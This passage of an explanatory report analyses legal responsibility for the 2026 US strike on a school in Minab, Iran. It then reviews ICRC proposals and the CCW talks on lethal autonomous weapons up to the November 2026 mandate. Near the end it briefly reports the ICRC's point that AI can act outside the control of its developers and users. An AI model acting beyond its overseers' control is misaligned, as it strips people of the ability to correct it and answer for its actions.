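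The US military has taken the narrower view. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel, who then headed Central Command, said that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

### What did anyone know about Minab?

Just Security thought a war crime unlikely on the facts known in March 2026, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school, and even gross negligence would not meet the Rome Statute's test. Amnesty International (2026) also raised the possibility of gross negligence that month, if the attackers had failed to recognise the school.

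In July, CNN cited three sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. These alerts are separate from the analyst's 2019 note, which never reached commanders.

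An officer who never learns that an entry is old is at most negligent. One who reads a warning and carries on may have accepted the risk, which comes close to the Yugoslavia tribunal's definition of recklessness. An alert about the targeted building would be strong evidence that the officer accepted the risk, but a notice that appears on thousands of entries gives the officer little information about any one of them.

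Long target lists also make it harder to hold an officer responsible. Suppose again that 2% of entries are out of date. An officer who skips the check on one target runs a 2% risk of attacking the wrong thing, which a court might not call substantial. But if the officer skips it on 1,000 targets, some are practically certain to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about one in 600 million. A court that judged each strike separately might still not convict the officer for any of them. It would make more sense to judge the decision to skip the checks, since that is when the officer accepted the risk.

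### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran is a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. On 17 September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd the same day, which Central Command denies carrying out.

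The mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from the attack on the naval base. It concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). It then found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026).

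The mission held that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the building's status went beyond negligence. It found that the United States acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission called this acting "wilfully", a term it defined to include recklessness. Early news reports said that US forces had relied on intelligence about an Iranian commander at the site, but Le Poidevin's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) corrected this to cite the school's closeness to the naval complex instead.

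In March, the mission had found that Israel "intentionally directed attacks against a civilian object" when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, as quoted in Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*. For Minab, the mission chose a different crime, for which recklessness can be enough under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach. The ICRC's study of customary law recognises that crime, but the Rome Statute does not list it separately. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I covers indiscriminate attacks only if the attacker knows that they will cause excessive civilian harm.

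The mission's charge that the attack was indiscriminate is also an awkward fit for a precise strike on one chosen building. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes the strike as a direct attack based on outdated intelligence. The charge is still defensible, since Article 51(4) counts an attack as indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and the school was not one.

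The finding is not binding, and it rests on "reasonable grounds", a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. It also concerns the United States as a whole, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular officer knew. The mission requested information and meetings in June but got no reply, so it had to judge what the Americans knew without their records. Its case is strong on verification but weaker on recklessness, which CNN's report of ignored alerts would help to establish if documents confirmed the report.

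### Commanders and lesser offences

Just Security also doubted that command responsibility would apply. It read Article 28 of the Rome Statute as requiring that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. But that is Article 28(b)'s test for civilian superiors. Military commanders meet the knowledge test in Article 28(a) if they "should have known", in the circumstances at the time, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes. They must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to report them for investigation and prosecution. Human Rights Watch applies the "should have known" test to civilian commanders as well.

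Just Security's mistake matters less than it might seem, because commanders answer for their subordinates' conduct only if it was criminal. If everyone below the commander was merely negligent, there was no war crime. But if officers recklessly ignored the alerts, and a court accepted recklessness as sufficient, a general who never asked about the checks could be liable too. Saying that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the data would not be a sufficient defense. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* notes that commanders must assess the reliability of what they receive.

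The International Criminal Court is unlikely to decide who is responsible. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so it could hear the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the matter, and the United States could veto a referral. The US federal war crimes statute offers little more prospect of a prosecution, since it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

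Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, is a more realistic charge. A prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. According to Just Security, a court-martial could follow if investigators trace the failure to update the entry to a specific person. But the offence applies only to uniformed service members, not to civilian analysts or Palantir's engineers, and it carries much lighter penalties than a war crime.

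### State responsibility and the duty to investigate

The United States can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907, to which it is a party, makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations. Someone must still show a breach, but the state is then responsible whether an analyst or a program introduced the error. Compensation is hard to collect because the immunity that Human Rights Watch described in 2015 protects the US government whether or not its forces used AI. The mission called for full reparations but cannot order them.

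States must also investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. Just Security argues that a credible allegation triggers this duty, and that US military rules impose it too. In March the Pentagon gave the Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Investigators interviewed service members and sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post. In July a Defense Department official told CNN that the investigation was still under way, and another official blamed the delay on mistakes going back years.

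CNN's sources also said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews. The Pentagon delayed the intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike, although one source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. President Donald Trump had already said in June that nobody did it on purpose. The Pentagon has not published its findings or shown who, if anyone, saw the alerts and chose to go ahead.

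## What new rules have the Red Cross and states proposed?

The United States already had a duty to verify its targets when it struck the school in Minab. Most proposals for new rules instead address the risk that a commander will launch an autonomous weapon without knowing what it will hit. The ICRC proposed rules to address this risk in May 2021, and states have argued since then about how many of them to accept.

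### The ICRC's position

The ICRC called for binding rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first ban covers weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An attacker who lacks a fair idea of what the weapon will strike cannot verify the target or weigh the civilian harm. A weapon that keeps learning after it is tested would likely fall under this ban, because the test results no longer apply to the weapon in use.

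The second proposed ban covers autonomous weapons that target people. A tank remains a military target while the weapon searches for it, but a soldier may be wounded or surrender at any moment, and the law then forbids the attack. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting machines make life-and-death decisions.

Other autonomous weapons would face limits, each of which helps the attacker with a duty described earlier.

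| Proposed limit | Reason | Duty it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of target: for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | They seldom turn into civilian objects | Verifying the target |
| Duration and area | The commander's information goes out of date | Verifying; constant care |
| Scale of use | A commander can weigh only the harm that is foreseeable | Proportionality |
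| Situation: for example, only where there are no civilians | A mistake is then less likely to kill civilians | Minimising civilian harm |
| Human supervision, with the ability to switch the weapon off | Circumstances change after launch | Cancelling or suspending the attack |

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the first limit with a bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian service. The bus was a military objective only because of how it was used, so a weapon that relied on an outdated description could kill civilian passengers.

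The August 2026 paper gives further reasons for the ban on targeting people. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might obtain or modify them. The ICRC's proposed clause would ban any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty.

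This is the more contestable of the two bans because it would apply "in all circumstances", even to a weapon guarding a stretch of front line where only enemy soldiers ever appear. Civilians would be in little danger there, so the case for the ban rests on protecting wounded and surrendering soldiers, and on the fear that the weapon will end up somewhere else. Limits on place and time could protect civilians without a complete ban, but they would not protect a soldier who is trying to surrender.

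### From informal talks to a draft

States extend the CCW by adding protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met the following year. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

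The principles were too general to guide a commander's decisions. In 2023 the parties therefore asked the Group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a draft called the rolling text, and the Group revised it over two and a half years.

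### What the rolling text contains

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if the operator has set the parameters of the target, so the Harpy NG would qualify even though its user has set it to look for radars.

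Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers feared the word "identify" would narrow the definition. The definition might then exclude a weapon that selected and attacked targets by itself if a person identified them.

The draft's central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It doesn't specify how much is needed, but lists measures that states should take to ensure it. A person should assess the legal obligations. Those responsible should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that they can anticipate and control the effects. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. These measures would help a commander carry out the duties in Article 57,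 especially when the weapon spends hours searching. But they are phrased as what states "should" do, and the duties themselves come from existing law.

The draft is firmer about the principle of accountability than about how to apply it. Under the draft, responsibility stays with states and people and cannot pass to machines. States must keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and have ways to investigate incidents. They should also train personnel and provide interfaces that operators can understand. Better records and clearer chains of command would help establish who knew what. They would not close the responsibility gap where a careful user could not have foreseen the death, because the draft creates no new offence and does not change the mental state that prosecutors must prove.

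### What changed by September 2026

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The table compares it with the December draft.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Can identify, select and engage without an operator's intervention | Keeps this core, but excludes attacks whose planners or operators determine the specific target and timing |
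| Unpredictable weapons | No use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | No ban on unpredictable weapons, according to the ICRC |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Limits on use | Targets, duration, area and number of attacks; a defined perimeter and "military objects" only | Scale of the operation, types of target, duration and area |
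| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without a person | France lists limits on such changes among the missing elements |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | Deactivation or neutralisation as far as feasible |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines | Cannot pass to machines |

Most details of the adopted text come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. It also includes the ICRC's complaint that the Group mostly confirmed general principles because states could not agree on what to ban or restrict.

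The wording on human involvement also changed. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the Group to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". After the final session, the United States praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment", a phrase that applies "human" only to judgment. Italy said that people could exercise both control and judgment directly or indirectly. This could allow a commander's control to consist of programming the weapon before launch.

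Several governments regretted what had been removed. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control.

Türkiye joined the consensus but said that the passages on control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. It also denied that the report could be the basis for a binding treaty. The states therefore agreed on less than the shared wording suggests. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the report as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

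### The November mandate

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the 128 parties endorsed the September elements and told the Group to spend two more years turning them into an instrument. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

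According to 日本時事新聞's description of the adopted document, the Group must write, by consensus, a text that sets out how the laws of war apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report will recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Group will meet for ten days a year, starting with sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and will report to the parties in 2028.

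The new mandate does more than extend the 2023 one, because it calls for the instrument itself rather than elements of one. But any state that opposes a binding protocol can block the resulting recommendation in 2028, just as it could have blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026.

The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to start negotiations immediately. It repeated its call for both bans and pointed to signs that AI can act outside the control of its developers and users.

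### Why states disagree

The United States wants a non-binding text. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that states could revise such a text more easily as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

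The American case is strongest for clauses that only restate the laws of war, which already bind states. It is weaker for a ban on weapons that target people, because existing law contains no such ban and a non-binding text cannot create one.

Russia likewise sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that autonomy could make their effects less harmful. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the method. Russia called the CCW the best forum and promised to work constructively, yet in November its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

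European governments have no common position. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a protocol on a strict timetable, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft by that year's meeting of the parties. Austria fears that without a protocol, each state will interpret the law in its own way, and it doubts that more discussion will resolve the remaining disputes.

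Switzerland also wants a binding instrument, but would accept one that combined legal and political commitments. France supports banning some systems and regulating others. It was open to a negotiating mandate but willing to settle for any mandate that everyone could accept. It also wanted experts to do more work on matters such as testing and the review of modified weapons. Britain mainly wanted to preserve the September consensus and keep legal, military and technical experts involved.

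Supporters of a treaty also worry about accountability. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that they see gaps in existing law, which places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, according to ThePrint. Campaigners say armies are adopting the technology faster than diplomats are writing rules for it.

States that want a treaty could get around the deadlock by moving the talks out of the CCW. They could then write strong rules without American or Russian consent, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel mines. But those rules would not bind countries that stayed out, which is partly why South Africa, a supporter of negotiations, warned against moving the talks. A less drastic option is Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a conference on a new protocol if a majority of its parties agree. Panama suggested in September that states explore it.

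### How many states want a treaty?

The published counts range from 42 to 163 because they measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states supported negotiating on that basis.

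Midway through the November conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gave a higher figure. But that figure counts states that want binding rules, and a government can want them without thinking that the rolling text is the right place to start.

The largest number comes from the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 163 states voted on 29 October for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. A state could vote in favour without supporting a binding instrument, so 98 is a better measure of support for a treaty, although it is the campaign's own count.

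### Would the rules cover software that recommends targets?

Maven, as officials have described it, falls outside both versions of the definition because a person decides whether to attack. The September report explicitly excludes attacks whose planners or operators determine the specific target and the timing. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates they chose is also outside the definition.

Systems with more than one operating mode are harder to classify. Shortly before the Group adopted the report, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, the Patriot's auto-fire mode makes it an autonomous weapon even while it is in manual mode. But in manual mode the operator chooses the target and when to fire, which is what the exclusion describes. States could reasonably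 disagree about whether the definition or the exclusion prevails.

The exclusion also applies when people choose a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that they must identify the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the system only a category, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

Suppose software lists 500 buildings, an officer approves the whole list without reading it, and linked drones attack them. It is hard to say that the officer determined those targets in any serious sense, though a government could reply that the officer saw a finite list and signed it. The chair's explanation supports the first view but sets no minimum for the time or evidence that approval requires. If the drones were not part of the same integrated system, the software would probably fall outside the proposed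 rules anyway.

The campaign's proposals come closer to covering such cases. Human Rights Watch (2021) described a treaty that would ban systems that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and require such control over other autonomous weapons. A hurried approval could fail this test, because the test depends on the quality of the human decision. Stop Killer Robots (2025) has urged states to keep the definition broad. But both proposals concern weapons systems, so they might still not cover a program that only produces a list for people to consider.

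The ICRC's two proposed bans have the same limit, and the ICRC deals with decision support in separate recommendations. The political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 expressly covers decision-support systems, but it is not binding.

Several measures in the Geneva draft would also suit Maven, including realistic testing, understandable interfaces and the investigation of incidents. The clause on automation bias is especially relevant to decision-support systems, because people using these systems spend their time reviewing a machine's proposals. A state could already adopt these measures for its own targeting software, but the Group's November mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).
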